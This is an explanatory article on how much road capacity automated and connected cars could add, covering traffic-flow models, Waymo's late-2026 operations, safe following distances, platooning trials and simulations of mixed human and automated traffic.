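# Self-driving cars and city traffic: how much road capacity automation can add, and what still prevents it from replacing human drivers

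## How road capacity is measured, and what self-driving cars do today

A self-driving car is one in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers have long hoped that such cars would ease congestion as well as spare people the work of driving. Human drivers need time to notice that the car ahead has braked, so they leave a gap. A computer reacts faster and could leave a smaller gap, which would let the same lane carry more cars. More cars would also get through each green light if they set off promptly. How much a real city would gain depends on a few quantities from traffic engineering and on what driverless cars can do today.

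### Flow, density and speed

Flow, or throughput, is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road at one moment. Multiply density by average speed and the result is flow:

flow = density × speed

Suppose each kilometre of a lane holds 20 cars, all travelling at 100 km/h. In one hour, a 100-kilometre column of 2,000 cars passes a person at the roadside.

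Packing more cars onto the road does not raise flow without limit, because drivers slow down as the road fills. Friedrich (2016), in *The Effect of Autonomous Vehicles on Traffic*, starts from one of the earliest models of this, which the engineer Greenshields fitted to his own observations. Speed falls in a straight line, from the free speed on an empty road to zero at the maximum density, where the cars stand in a jam. With v for speed, k for density and q for flow:

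v = v_free × (1 − k / k_max)

q = v_free × (k − k² / k_max)

The graph of the second equation is an arch. Flow is zero on an empty road because there are no cars, and zero in a standing jam because nothing moves. In this model, flow peaks at half the maximum density. That peak is the capacity, the highest flow that a lane, road or intersection can sustain.

Every flow below capacity can therefore occur at two different combinations of density and speed. A lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour both when 15 cars per kilometre travel at 100 km/h and when 60 cars per kilometre travel at 25 km/h.

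When heavy demand nearly fills a road, a small disturbance, such as hard braking or a clumsy merge, can tip the whole stream into congestion, and flow falls abruptly instead of following the smooth arch. Friedrich cites one estimate of 5 to 6 percent for this "capacity drop", and German motorway studies that found between 4 and 12 percent. The drop occurs because drivers leaving the front of a jam keep larger gaps than they did before the breakdown.

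The flow at which a given stretch of road jams can also vary from day to day, so Friedrich treats capacity as a random quantity with a typical value and a spread. For three-lane motorways, the standard deviation is about 600 vehicles an hour, which he calls unexpectedly wide. Any single capacity figure, including those researchers calculate for automated traffic, is therefore best read as a typical value rather than a guarantee.

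### Headway, time gap and saturation flow

Headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point. Friedrich puts the observed capacity of a motorway lane at 2,200 vehicles an hour, which gives an average headway of 1.64 seconds (3,600 seconds / 2,200 vehicles). At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, each car has about 45 metres of road, including its own length. This is a density of 22 cars per kilometre. Multiplying that density by the speed gives the same flow of 2,200 vehicles an hour.

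The time gap is shorter than the headway because it runs from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next, which leaves out the time the first vehicle takes to pass. A car 4.5 metres long passes in 0.16 seconds at 100 km/h, so a headway of 1.64 seconds contains a time gap of about 1.48 seconds. The difference hardly matters at that speed, but at 22.5 km/h the same car takes 0.72 seconds to pass, and automation can shorten the time gap but not the car's length. Writers, including Friedrich, often use the two terms interchangeably, so published figures need some care.

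At a traffic light, where cars start from a standstill, engineers use another measure, saturation flow, which is the rate at which a queue would cross the stop line if the light stayed green. Friedrich gives 1.8 seconds per car for a level, straight lane of adequate width, or 2,000 cars an hour. Trucks and buses need 3.15 seconds each, and trucks with semi-trailers need 4.5. Fewer cars get through in practice because the light is red part of the time. A lane that has green for half the hour passes about 1,000.

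### Motorways, city streets and the people in the cars

Each of those measures applies to a different kind of road. A motorway's capacity depends on how much traffic its open lanes can carry before the flow becomes unstable, and on how much its entries, exits and merges can handle. On a city street, the intersections set the limit. If a lane could carry 2,200 cars an hour between two intersections but the next light lets only 1,000 through, the lane carries only 1,000.

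Capacity results for motorways and city streets are not interchangeable. Closer following at 100 km/h raises the capacity of a motorway lane, but in a city the gain has to come from how fast a queue gets moving and how an intersection divides its time among the streets that meet there. Large percentage gains in "road capacity" usually refer to a motorway lane, so applying them to a downtown grid overstates the gain to expect there.

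Vehicles per hour is easier to count, but the measure that matters to a city is people per hour, which is the flow of vehicles multiplied by the average number of people in each. At 1.5 people per car, a lane with 2,200 cars an hour moves 3,300 people. Unlike a human-driven car, a driverless car can travel empty. If half the cars in that lane were empty and the rest averaged 1.5 people each, the lane would carry the same number of cars but only 1,650 people an hour.

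Automation could increase the number of cars on a street while reducing the number of people the street carries. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no driver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo's cars covered in California between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard.

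### Automated cars and connected cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into six levels according to how much of the driving remains with the person.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times, ready to take over |
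| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Stays in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions with no human supervision | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, lists General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as Level 2 systems, which are widely available to the public. Level 3 cars are very rare, Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and Level 5 does not yet exist. The "stated conditions" of Level 4 make up a system's operating domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and other circumstances its makers designed it for.

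The levels leave out something that matters a great deal for capacity, namely whether cars exchange information. People who write about self-driving cars and traffic often have one of these in mind and cite evidence about another:

- Driver assistance. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set time gap to the car ahead, using the car's own sensors. A person is still in charge and can usually choose the gap.
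- A car that drives itself on its own sensors. A Level 4 car needs no radio message from the car in front. It also need not follow closely. Its developer may well program it to keep a longer gap than an impatient commuter would.
- Cars that communicate. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds speed and braking data that arrive by radio from the vehicles ahead, so a car can begin to brake before its own sensors detect any change. Cars that travel this way at short gaps form a platoon. A person may still be steering each of them.

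A Level 1 car can therefore be connected even when a Level 4 car is not. Friedrich expects communication to help mainly with stability, because cars that can anticipate what the vehicles ahead will do damp the disturbances that set off jams. In his model, he also assumes that traffic made up only of autonomous vehicles would be fully stable and would avoid the capacity drop. He could not measure this because no road yet carries such traffic.

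The distinction also explains why recent commercial progress has not been aimed at road capacity. The argument for higher capacity depends on short gaps between cars, which communication makes easier to keep. The makers of the Level 4 cars behind that progress set out to remove the driver and were not particularly interested in shortening the gaps.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. It began in 2009 as a Google project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026, twice the level of April 2025. Growth in California has slowed since then. Hubbard's figures show a record of about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, only about 8 percent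 above the April peak.

The number of places Waymo serves depends on who is counting, and when:

- In mid-August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave 15 US cities.
- On September 1, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas.
- A day later Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities.
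- On October 30, Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 cities.
- On November 17, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas, a figure from the company.

The later counts are not consistently higher, so they probably differ more because of definitions than because of growth. "City", "metropolitan area" and "operating area" can mean different things, and some services are only partly open. In Las Vegas, for instance, Waymo was still admitting riders gradually in late October, in a 24-square-mile area.

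Recall filings give the firmest numbers for Waymo's fleet. In June 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acknowledged a recall of 3,871 of the company's fifth-generation driving systems (NHTSA, 2026). Two recalls in November each covered 4,488 cars of the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The first target looks very hard to meet, since the November filings covered only about 4,500 cars.

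Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, the distance its cars cover with no human driver inside, whether or not a passenger is aboard. By Waymo's count, the total for its five longest-running areas was 220.6 million through March 2026 and 271.3 million through June, an increase of about 3.9 million miles a week. That excludes newer cities, so it is consistent with the more than 4 million a week that Alvarez (2026) reported in June in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. The weekly total has probably risen since. In California alone, the cars covered 33.3 million miles from July to September, roughly 2.5 million a week and 18 percent more than in the previous quarter. Hubbard adds that most of the extra driving was done without passengers.

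Waymo's American rivals include Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. They are hard to compare with Waymo because, as IIHS points out, federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. In China, the main operators are Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide. Chinese companies are also seeking business abroad. The Star reported in August 2026 that Pony.ai and the ride-hailing company Uber would put 2,000 robotaxis on the road in Europe.

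These fleets make up a tiny share of city traffic. IIHS found that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas, while human drivers drove about 222 billion in the same places, a ratio of about one to 4,400. Waymo now covers 50 million miles a quarter, but even at that pace its share of the driving in those areas would stay well below 1 percent. Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger put more than 900 Waymo cars in a Los Angeles service area of just over 310 square kilometres, or about three cars per square kilometre. In the San Francisco area, the figure is closer to one and a half. With so few cars, any effect on a city's road capacity would be too small to detect, so the evidence on capacity has to come from models and smaller-scale trials.

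Waymo's cars also don't drive on freeways, where shorter gaps between cars would increase capacity most directly. The company had used freeways in five of its areas, but it stopped all freeway driving in November 2026 after California banned it from the state's freeways. For now, its fleet keeps to surface streets, where intersections limit capacity.

A city planning for self-driving cars would want to know how many more cars its lanes and junctions could carry as the automated share grows. It would also want to know how many more people would travel in them, once empty cars and extra trips have used some of the added capacity, and how safely a driverless car can keep the short gaps that these gains depend on.

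## How following distance sets the capacity of a motorway lane

Each car on a motorway takes up its own length plus the empty road in front of it. Part of that space stays the same at any speed: the car itself and the couple of metres that drivers leave in a standing queue. Call this part L. The rest grows with speed, because a car that keeps a time gap of T seconds at v metres per second needs another vT metres. The headway is therefore (L + vT) / v seconds, and dividing 3,600 by it gives the flow in vehicles per hour:

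q = 3600v / (L + vT)

Suppose cars are 4.5 metres long and stop 2 metres apart, so L is 6.5 metres, and they travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The lane then carries today's 2,200 vehicles an hour when T is about 1.4 seconds. T excludes the 2-metre standstill gap, which adds only 0.08 seconds at this speed. Halving T to 0.7 seconds raises the flow to 3,750 vehicles an hour, a gain of 70 percent rather than 100 because L stays the same.

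Driving faster adds little capacity. With a time gap T of one second, the lane carries about 2,860 vehicles an hour at 90 km/h and 3,040 at 126 km/h. It could never reach 3,600, because each car takes up the one-second gap plus the time the car itself needs to pass.

T can vary with speed. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports that current automated cars follow more closely than human drivers at medium and high speeds but leave longer gaps in queues.

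### Platoons

A platoon keeps most of its gaps very short and leaves one long gap behind the last car, so that the next platoon has room to stop. Take N cars of length ℓ, with a short gap g between neighbours and a long gap G before the next platoon. From the front of one platoon to the front of the next there are N car lengths, N − 1 short gaps and one long one. The flow is

q = 3600vN / (Nℓ + (N − 1)g + G)

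When N is 1, there are no short gaps and the formula becomes the one for single cars. The table gives the flow at 25 m/s for cars 4.5 metres long with 5 metres between them inside the platoon. The long gap is 2 metres plus the distance a car covers in T seconds.

| T between platoons | Single cars | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4,740 | 6,320 | 7,580 | 8,420 | 9,020 |
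| 1.0 s | 2,860 | 4,390 | 6,000 | 7,350 | 8,490 |
| 1.5 s | 2,050 | 3,360 | 4,970 | 6,520 | 8,020 |
| 2.0 s | 1,590 | 2,730 | 4,240 | 5,850 | 7,590 |

Most of the gain comes with short platoons. At a T of 1.5 seconds, pairing the cars raises the flow by almost two thirds, while lengthening platoons from eight cars to 20 raises it by less than a quarter. The flow can't exceed about 9,470 at any platoon length, because that is the figure for an endless line of cars 5 metres apart.

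Platoons also make the lane's capacity less sensitive to the long gap. Lengthening T from one second to two reduces the flow of single cars by 44 percent, but that of eight-car platoons by only 20 percent. Platoons can therefore keep a generous distance from one another with less loss of capacity, which is the idea's main attraction for a cautious engineer. Whether 5 metres is an acceptable gap inside the platoon depends on what happens when one of its cars brakes.

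### The shortest gap that guarantees no collision

A car needs to follow far enough behind to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The gap must allow for the distance the follower travels before its own brakes take effect, and for the possibility that it brakes less hard than the car in front.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines a safe following gap as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Under RSS, a gap is safe if the follower avoids a collision even in the worst case that the rules allow. In that case, the leader brakes at its maximum rate, b_f, while the follower accelerates at a rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b_r until it stops.

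If the follower's brakes are the weaker ones, the two cars are closest either at the start or after both have stopped. It is therefore enough to compare stopping distances. From a speed of v_f, the leader travels v_f² / 2b_f before it stops. The follower travels vρ + ½aρ² while it responds, which leaves it at a speed of v + aρ, and then another (v + aρ)² / 2b_r under braking. The safe gap is the difference:

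d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

If the result is negative, the rules set it to zero.

The rules also state what a car must do once the gap becomes too short, for example when another car cuts in. Within its response time, it must start braking at b_r or harder, and it must continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the car in front never brakes harder than b_f or rolls backwards. The induction works because each dangerous period ends in a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument then applies to the next one.

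For two cars at the same speed, with a follower that does not accelerate during its response, the formula shortens to

d = vρ + (v² / 2) × (1/b_r − 1/b_f)

The first term is the distance the follower travels before it starts to brake, and the second is the extra distance it needs to stop if its brakes are weaker than the leader's. At 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 seconds, the first term is 12.5 metres. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the second term is 13 metres, so the follower needs a gap of 25.5 metres. If both brake equally hard, the second term is zero and 12.5 metres is enough.

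Adding 6.5 metres for the car and the standstill gap turns each result into a flow:

| Assumption, at 25 m/s | Safe gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal brakes, 0.5 s response | 12.5 m | 4,740 |
| Leader brakes at 8 m/s², follower at 6, no response time | 13.0 m | 4,610 |
| Leader at 8, follower at 6, 0.5 s response | 25.5 m | 2,810 |
| The same, but the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² as it responds | 30.0 m | 2,460 |
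| Leader at 12, follower at 6, 0.5 s response | 38.5 m | 2,000 |
| Leader stops dead, follower at 6, 0.5 s response | 64.6 m | 1,270 |

Eliminating a computer's response time would add slightly less capacity than letting it count on equal brakes. At this speed, uncertainty about the brakes reduces capacity about as much as response time does, although people who expect automation to fill the motorways usually talk about reaction time. The brakes matter more at higher speeds, because the braking term grows with the square of speed and the response term only in proportion to it. With these brakes, the two terms are equal at 24 m/s. The safe flow therefore peaks at about 64 km/h, at some 2,900 vehicles an hour, and falls as traffic speeds up.

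The last two rows of the table show how cautious assumptions about the leader's braking reduce capacity. A follower can't tell how hard the car ahead is able to brake. If its developer allows for a sports car that brakes at 12 m/s², the lane carries fewer vehicles than it does today. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a follower that assumes no limit on the leader's braking has to treat every car in front as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow normally. They propose that regulators set the assumed values, since these determine what any driver, human or robot, may expect of everyone else. The values could differ for wet or icy roads. If rain reduced both cars' braking by a quarter, the safe gap in the example would grow from 25.5 metres to about 30.

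*Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* notes that RSS fails to cover the case where the follower has the better brakes. If the brakes in the example are swapped, so that the leader can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower at 8, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the leader brakes for half a second before the follower does, and the follower then needs another 1.5 seconds to match its speed. By then the follower has gained 3 metres, so the cars would have collided if the gap had been any shorter, even though the follower would have stopped first on an empty road. Still, 3 metres is a very short gap, and a platoon with the weakest brakes at the front and the strongest at the back could be much tighter than one in random order.

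Human drivers do not meet the standard either. At 25 m/s and 2,200 vehicles an hour, the average gap between bumpers is about 36 metres. A driver with the weaker brakes of the example needs 38 metres when reacting in one second, and more than 50 when reacting in 1.5 seconds. The short gap rarely causes a crash because the car ahead hardly ever makes a full emergency stop without warning. Part of the distance a computer could save by reacting faster therefore goes into a safety margin that people do without. A manufacturer may find it hard to defend a gap below the standard in court, because it has written its following distance into software.

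### Estimates for fully automated traffic

Published estimates of the capacity of a lane with only automated cars range from about a third more than today's to almost four times today's. Most of the difference comes from the gap between cars that each study assumes.

*Highway Capacity Benefits from Using Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication and Sensors for Collision Avoidance* (Tientrakool, Ho and Maxemchuk, 2011) calculates safe distances much as in the example above. It reports capacity gains of 43 percent for cars with sensors and 273 percent for cars that also communicate with each other. The average gaps, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Sensors in vehicles can improve highway capacity by 43 percent* (2015), are 30.56 metres for cars with neither technology, 19.91 metres with sensors and 5.03 metres with both. With 4.5 metres added for the length of each car,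 these distances alone imply gains of 44 and 268 percent, close to the study's figures.

A car with only sensors has to leave extra room in case the car ahead can brake harder than it can. Cars that communicate can agree on a common braking rate before an emergency stop, so they don't need that extra room. The remaining gap of 5 metres is the distance a car covers in 0.2 seconds at 90 km/h. The 273 percent figure therefore depends on the radio link always working and the brakes always delivering the agreed rate.

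The Toronto model comes from Olia, Razavi and colleagues (2017), who added automated cars to a simulation of individual vehicles, including their merging. If every car cooperates by radio, a lane carries up to 6,450 vehicles an hour. The abstract gives this as a 300 percent improvement, but 6,450 is three times 2,150, an ordinary figure for a motorway lane, so the gain is probably 200 percent. At 25 m/s, that flow leaves about 9.5 metres between cars. For automated cars that do not communicate, Olia and colleagues found that capacity hardly depended on how many there were. Tientrakool and colleagues found a 43 percent gain, and the difference suggests that sensors add capacity only if cars are programmed to use them to follow more closely.

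California's PATH programme, a state and university research effort that began in 1986, based its estimates on platoons. It calculated that a lane could carry about 5,700 vehicles an hour at 65 mph (29 m/s), with eight cars in each platoon, 6.5 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons. The platoon formula gives the same result if the cars are 5 metres long.

The lowest figure is meant for actual road planning. The *Traffic and Safety Analysis Procedures Manual* (2024), from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), allows for an increase from 2,400 vehicles an hour per lane to up to 3,200 once all cars are automated and connected. Its factors come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference. The percentage gain is larger on poorer roads, at 52 percent where a lane now carries 2,100 and 78 percent where it carries 1,800, so all three cases end at about 3,200.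 TxDOT explains that narrow lanes and missing shoulders make human drivers keep larger gaps but do not affect an automated system.

| Estimate | Vehicles per hour per lane | Gap between cars |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane today | 2,200 | 36 m |
| Tientrakool and colleagues, sensors only | 3,150 (43% above today) | 19.91 m |
| TxDOT | 3,200 | 24 m |
| PATH, eight-car platoons | 5,700 | 6.5 m, then 60 m |
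| Olia and colleagues, all cars cooperating | 6,450 | 9.5 m |
| Tientrakool and colleagues, all cars communicating | 8,200 (273% above today) | 5.03 m |

The gaps for today's lane, TxDOT, and Olia and colleagues are calculated from their flows at 25 m/s; the others come from the studies. TxDOT's gap of 24 metres is close to the 25.5 metres that a car with a half-second response and weaker brakes needs to be safe on its own, so the TxDOT estimate is plausible even if cars don't coordinate their braking. The three highest estimates are possible only if cars do coordinate their braking or passengers accept some risk of a collision.

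### What merging and lane changing cost

Most of these figures are for what engineers call pipeline capacity, the capacity of a lane that no car enters or leaves. Cars on a real motorway have to get on and off, and a car can move into a lane only where there is room for it.

The PATH platoons run about 146 metres apart, measured from the front of one to the front of the next, including a 60-metre gap. A car that enters the gap by itself needs 60 metres ahead of it and 60 metres behind, so the gap has to grow to 125 metres, counting the car's own length. If every gap held one such car, the lane would have nine cars in every 211 metres instead of eight in every 146, and the flow would drop by 22 percent, from 5,700 cars an hour to about 4,460. The space becomes available again once the newcomer has closed up to the platoon. Leaving also takes extra space, because a car in the middle of a platoon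 has to open gaps in front and behind before it can pull out safely.

PATH deducted 25 percent from the capacity of its platoon lane to allow for this manoeuvring, leaving an estimated usable capacity of about 4,300 vehicles an hour. That is still nearly twice what a lane carries now.

The ramps may be the harder limit. In *Entrance Capacity of an Automated Highway System*, Hall, Nowroozi and Tsao (2001) found that an automated motorway with a total capacity of around 20,000 vehicles an hour would need entrances and exits no more than about 2 kilometres apart. If the average trip is 20 kilometres, for example, keeping 20,000 cars an hour flowing requires 1,000 to enter and 1,000 to leave along every kilometre each hour. With ramps every 2 kilometres, each entrance takes in 2,000 cars an hour, nearly a full lane of ordinary motorway traffic. Each exit sends as many onto the local streets,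 where a lane with a green light half the time passes about 1,000 an hour.

Hall and colleagues found it most promising to have cars form platoons on the ramp and join the motorway together. They were unsure whether entering in a tight platoon is safe, and whether cars could exit quickly enough, since they have to separate before they leave. They also favoured separate entrances for automated cars, to avoid having them weave across lanes full of human drivers.

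Human drivers reduce capacity further wherever they share the road with cautious automated cars, because they tend to cut into the gaps those cars leave in front. In a simulation in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026), cut-ins made capacity about 7 percent lower when half the cars were automated than when none were.

### What platoons have done on real roads

The best-known demonstration took place in August 1997 on Interstate 15 near San Diego, where PATH ran eight Buick LeSabres in a platoon along 12 kilometres of carpool lanes. The cars steered by magnets set into the road surface, exchanged speed and acceleration by radio, and kept 6.5 metres apart at motorway speed with passengers on board. This showed that computers could control a line of cars at such distances. But the lanes were closed to other traffic, so no vehicles merged into the platoon, and the engineers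 had prepared both the cars and the road. The American government withdrew from the programme soon afterwards, and nobody built an automated motorway.

Later trials did not need special roads. In 2012 SARTRE, a European project that included Volvo, ran a convoy of two trucks and three cars among ordinary traffic on a public motorway near Barcelona. The vehicles travelled at 85 km/h with gaps of about 6 metres. A professional driver steered the lead truck, and the other vehicles followed automatically.

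Since then most of the effort has gone into trucks, because a truck that follows another closely meets less air resistance and uses less fuel. A haulage company can calculate how much money that saves. Six European manufacturers sent small truck platoons to Rotterdam in 2016. In 2018 and 2019 the truck maker MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker ran pairs of trucks between Munich and Nuremberg, 12 to 15 metres apart and with a driver in each, for about 35,000 kilometres. They reported fuel savings of 3 to 4 percent. In 2021 a Japanese government project ran three trucks about 9 metres apart at 80 km/h on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, with nobody in the driver's seat of the two that followed.

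Platooning had little commercial success. Daimler, the largest truck maker, gave it up in 2019 after several years of tests. The savings in its tests were smaller than expected, partly because platoons kept breaking up in traffic and the trucks burned fuel to catch up.

Truck platoons would also save some road space. German law requires heavy trucks to keep 50 metres apart on motorways, so two 16.5-metre trucks take up 133 metres, counting the gap in front of each. If the second truck followed 15 metres behind the first, the pair would take up 98 metres, about a quarter less. But the pair would block more than 45 metres of the lane beside entrance ramps, making it harder for cars to join the motorway, and longer platoons would make it harder still.

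These trials showed that a few well-maintained vehicles can hold gaps of 6 to 15 metres for hours. None of them measured capacity, which would take hundreds of vehicles on one stretch of road.

### Many mild collisions or few severe ones

A 5-metre gap is far shorter than a car needs to be safe on its own. Supporters of platoons have long accepted this, but they argue that a collision at a very short distance does little harm. When the leader brakes, the difference in speed between the two cars takes time to build up, and a follower that is almost touching the leader hits it while the difference is still small.

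In the worked example, the leader brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, and the follower starts to brake at 6 m/s² half a second later. With a gap of 1 metre, the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of 14 km/h. The impact speed rises to 20 km/h at 5 metres and peaks at 33 km/h at about 18 metres. Larger gaps reduce it, and at 25.5 metres the cars do not collide. A radio link that cut the delay to 0.1 seconds would lower the impact speed at 1 metre to about 8 km/h.

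Very short gaps and long gaps can therefore both be justified, while intermediate gaps are the worst. A car has to pass through that intermediate range every time it joins or leaves a platoon.

In the American automated-highway programme of the 1990s, one camp wanted platoons, while the other wanted every car to keep enough distance to stop by itself, for good reasons. A hard stop that causes no collision between two well-spaced cars can cause seven in an eight-car platoon. A bump of 14 km/h is trivial in a car park, but between cars travelling at 90 km/h it may push one into the next lane, where the relative speeds are no longer small. Passengers may also not accept a system that plans for collisions, however gentle. *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems* (Godbole and Lygeros, 2000), a PATH report, calculates the minimum spacing at which two vehicles do not collide,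 given their speeds and capabilities, and compares designs on both safety and capacity. Such a calculation can show how much capacity each design gives up, in vehicles per hour, but choosing between designs also requires a judgement about how many small crashes are worth one large one.

The highest capacity estimates depend on an agreed braking rate, which shifts risk from one car to another. Suppose the cars in a platoon brake at no more than 5 m/s² so that the one with the weakest brakes can match the others. Leaving reaction time aside, the first car then needs 62.5 metres to stop from 25 m/s, although it could stop in 39 metres at full force. If something falls onto the road 39 metres ahead, the first car can either brake at the agreed rate and hit it at 55 km/h, or brake at full force and put the cars behind at risk of a collision. Someone has to choose between these in advance, and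 the people in the first car and those in the second have opposite interests.

Close following mainly benefits the drivers further back, who would otherwise sit in a queue, while the people in the following car take the risk. Closing the gap from 25 metres to 5 gets that car to its destination only 0.8 seconds earlier. The follower is also normally blamed for a rear-end crash, and the RSS safety model likewise makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance. If the crash happened because the leader's transmitter failed or its owner had neglected the brakes, the follower's manufacturer would have to prove it. A manufacturer that is liable for its cars' crashes has little reason to offer 5-metre gaps unless the law protects it or someone pays it to.

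A failed radio link is the hardest case, because the platoon can't return to safe distances immediately. Without the link, each follower in the example needs a gap of 25.5 metres instead of 5. A platoon of eight has seven gaps, so the last car has to drop back more than 140 metres relative to the first. If it drives 5 m/s (18 km/h) slower than the first car, this takes almost half a minute. Until then, the cars are too close together to stop safely if the leader brakes hard.

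## What happens when automated and human-driven cars share the road

The highest capacity estimates assume that every car in the lane is connected. Kittelson, an American traffic engineering firm, expects this only after 2050, and perhaps only on roads reserved for connected cars. Until then, connected cars will share the road with cars that send no data. A connected car can follow closely only behind another connected car, because behind any other it has to rely on its own sensors and keep a longer gap.

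### Why capacity lags behind the automated share

Suppose a share p of the cars are connected and mix with the others at random. A given car is connected with probability p, and so is the car in front of it, so both are connected with probability p². At a share of 20 percent, only 4 percent of cars can keep a short gap. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, calculate capacity this way. If h is the ordinary headway and h_c the headway between two connected cars, then

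average headway = p² × h_c + (1 − p²) × h

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a research review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), cites a field test that can be used to calculate a realistic h_c. In that test, CACC reduced the time gap to 0.6 seconds, from the 1.1 to 2.2 seconds typical of ACC. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car's length and the standstill gap add 0.26 seconds, so h_c is 0.86 seconds. Today's 2,200 vehicles an hour correspond to an h of 1.64 seconds.

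| Connected share | Average headway | Vehicles per hour | Gain, random order | Gain if connected cars travel together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 s | 2,240 | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.44 s | 2,500 | 13% | 31% |
| 80% | 1.14 s | 3,160 | 44% | 61% |
| 100% | 0.86 s | 4,190 | 90% | 90% |

If the cars are in random order, more than half of the total gain comes as the last fifth of them become connected. The final column shows the most that better ordering could achieve. If all the connected cars travel in one group, nearly every one follows another connected car, and the share of short gaps rises from p² to p.

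Putting radio transmitters in ordinary cars would have the same effect without any regrouping, because a connected car could then follow any car closely, even one driven by a person. If 20 percent of cars were connected, this would multiply the capacity gain by five.

The formula optimistically assumes that automated cars follow a human-driven car as closely as human drivers do. If they leave an extra half second, capacity at first falls as their share grows. It is about 3 percent below today's level when automated cars make up 20 percent of traffic, and it returns to today's level only when they reach 39 percent.

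### What simulations find at each share

Shladover, Su and Lu (2012), in *Impacts of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Freeway Traffic Flow*, simulated a motorway with rising shares of ACC and CACC cars. ACC hardly changed lane capacity at any share. CACC raised capacity greatly, but only once a moderate to high percentage of cars had it. When the other cars carried transmitters, capacity rose at lower shares of CACC cars.

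Their simulation used time gaps that members of the public had chosen in a road test, whereas most earlier work had assumed the gaps. *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes the first 12 drivers in that test. Their choices were spread fairly evenly between the longest and shortest settings with ordinary ACC, but they strongly preferred the shortest with CACC. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports the same preference from the follow-on study.

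That is encouraging for capacity, since passengers have to accept short gaps before a road can benefit from them. But the drivers also tended to switch the systems off in dense traffic instead of choosing another gap, and a system adds no capacity in heavy traffic if people turn it off. The systems in the test could not handle stop-and-go traffic, though many newer ones can.

The often-quoted figure of "up to 31 percent" more capacity at a 50 percent share comes from Sala and Soriguera's *Capacity of a freeway lane with platoons of autonomous vehicles* (2021). According to the US Department of Transportation's *Modeling Study on Connected and Fully Automated Vehicle Platoons* (2024), the model gives 31 percent if connected cars actively form platoons and 14 percent if they form them only by chance. These are close to the 31 and 13 percent in the table above, so the order of the cars alone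 could account for the difference between the two results. Both results rest on cautious assumptions about radio delay and how much the cars' brakes differ. More optimistic assumptions raise them to 49 and 21 percent. The model covers steady, free-flowing traffic, so it leaves out much of what happens at ramps.

Fourteen American state transport departments, led by Oregon's, paid for Kittelson's study, which produced capacity estimates for planners. Kittelson used simulation because there were too few data from automated cars in real mixed traffic. The simulation included merging and weaving sections, which many earlier studies had left out. Capacity rose from 2,400 vehicles an hour per lane to about 3,200 when all cars were connected and automated. TxDOT's figures are the same, but they come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, and Kittelson had presented its results to the manual's committee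 for inclusion, so they are not independent confirmation.

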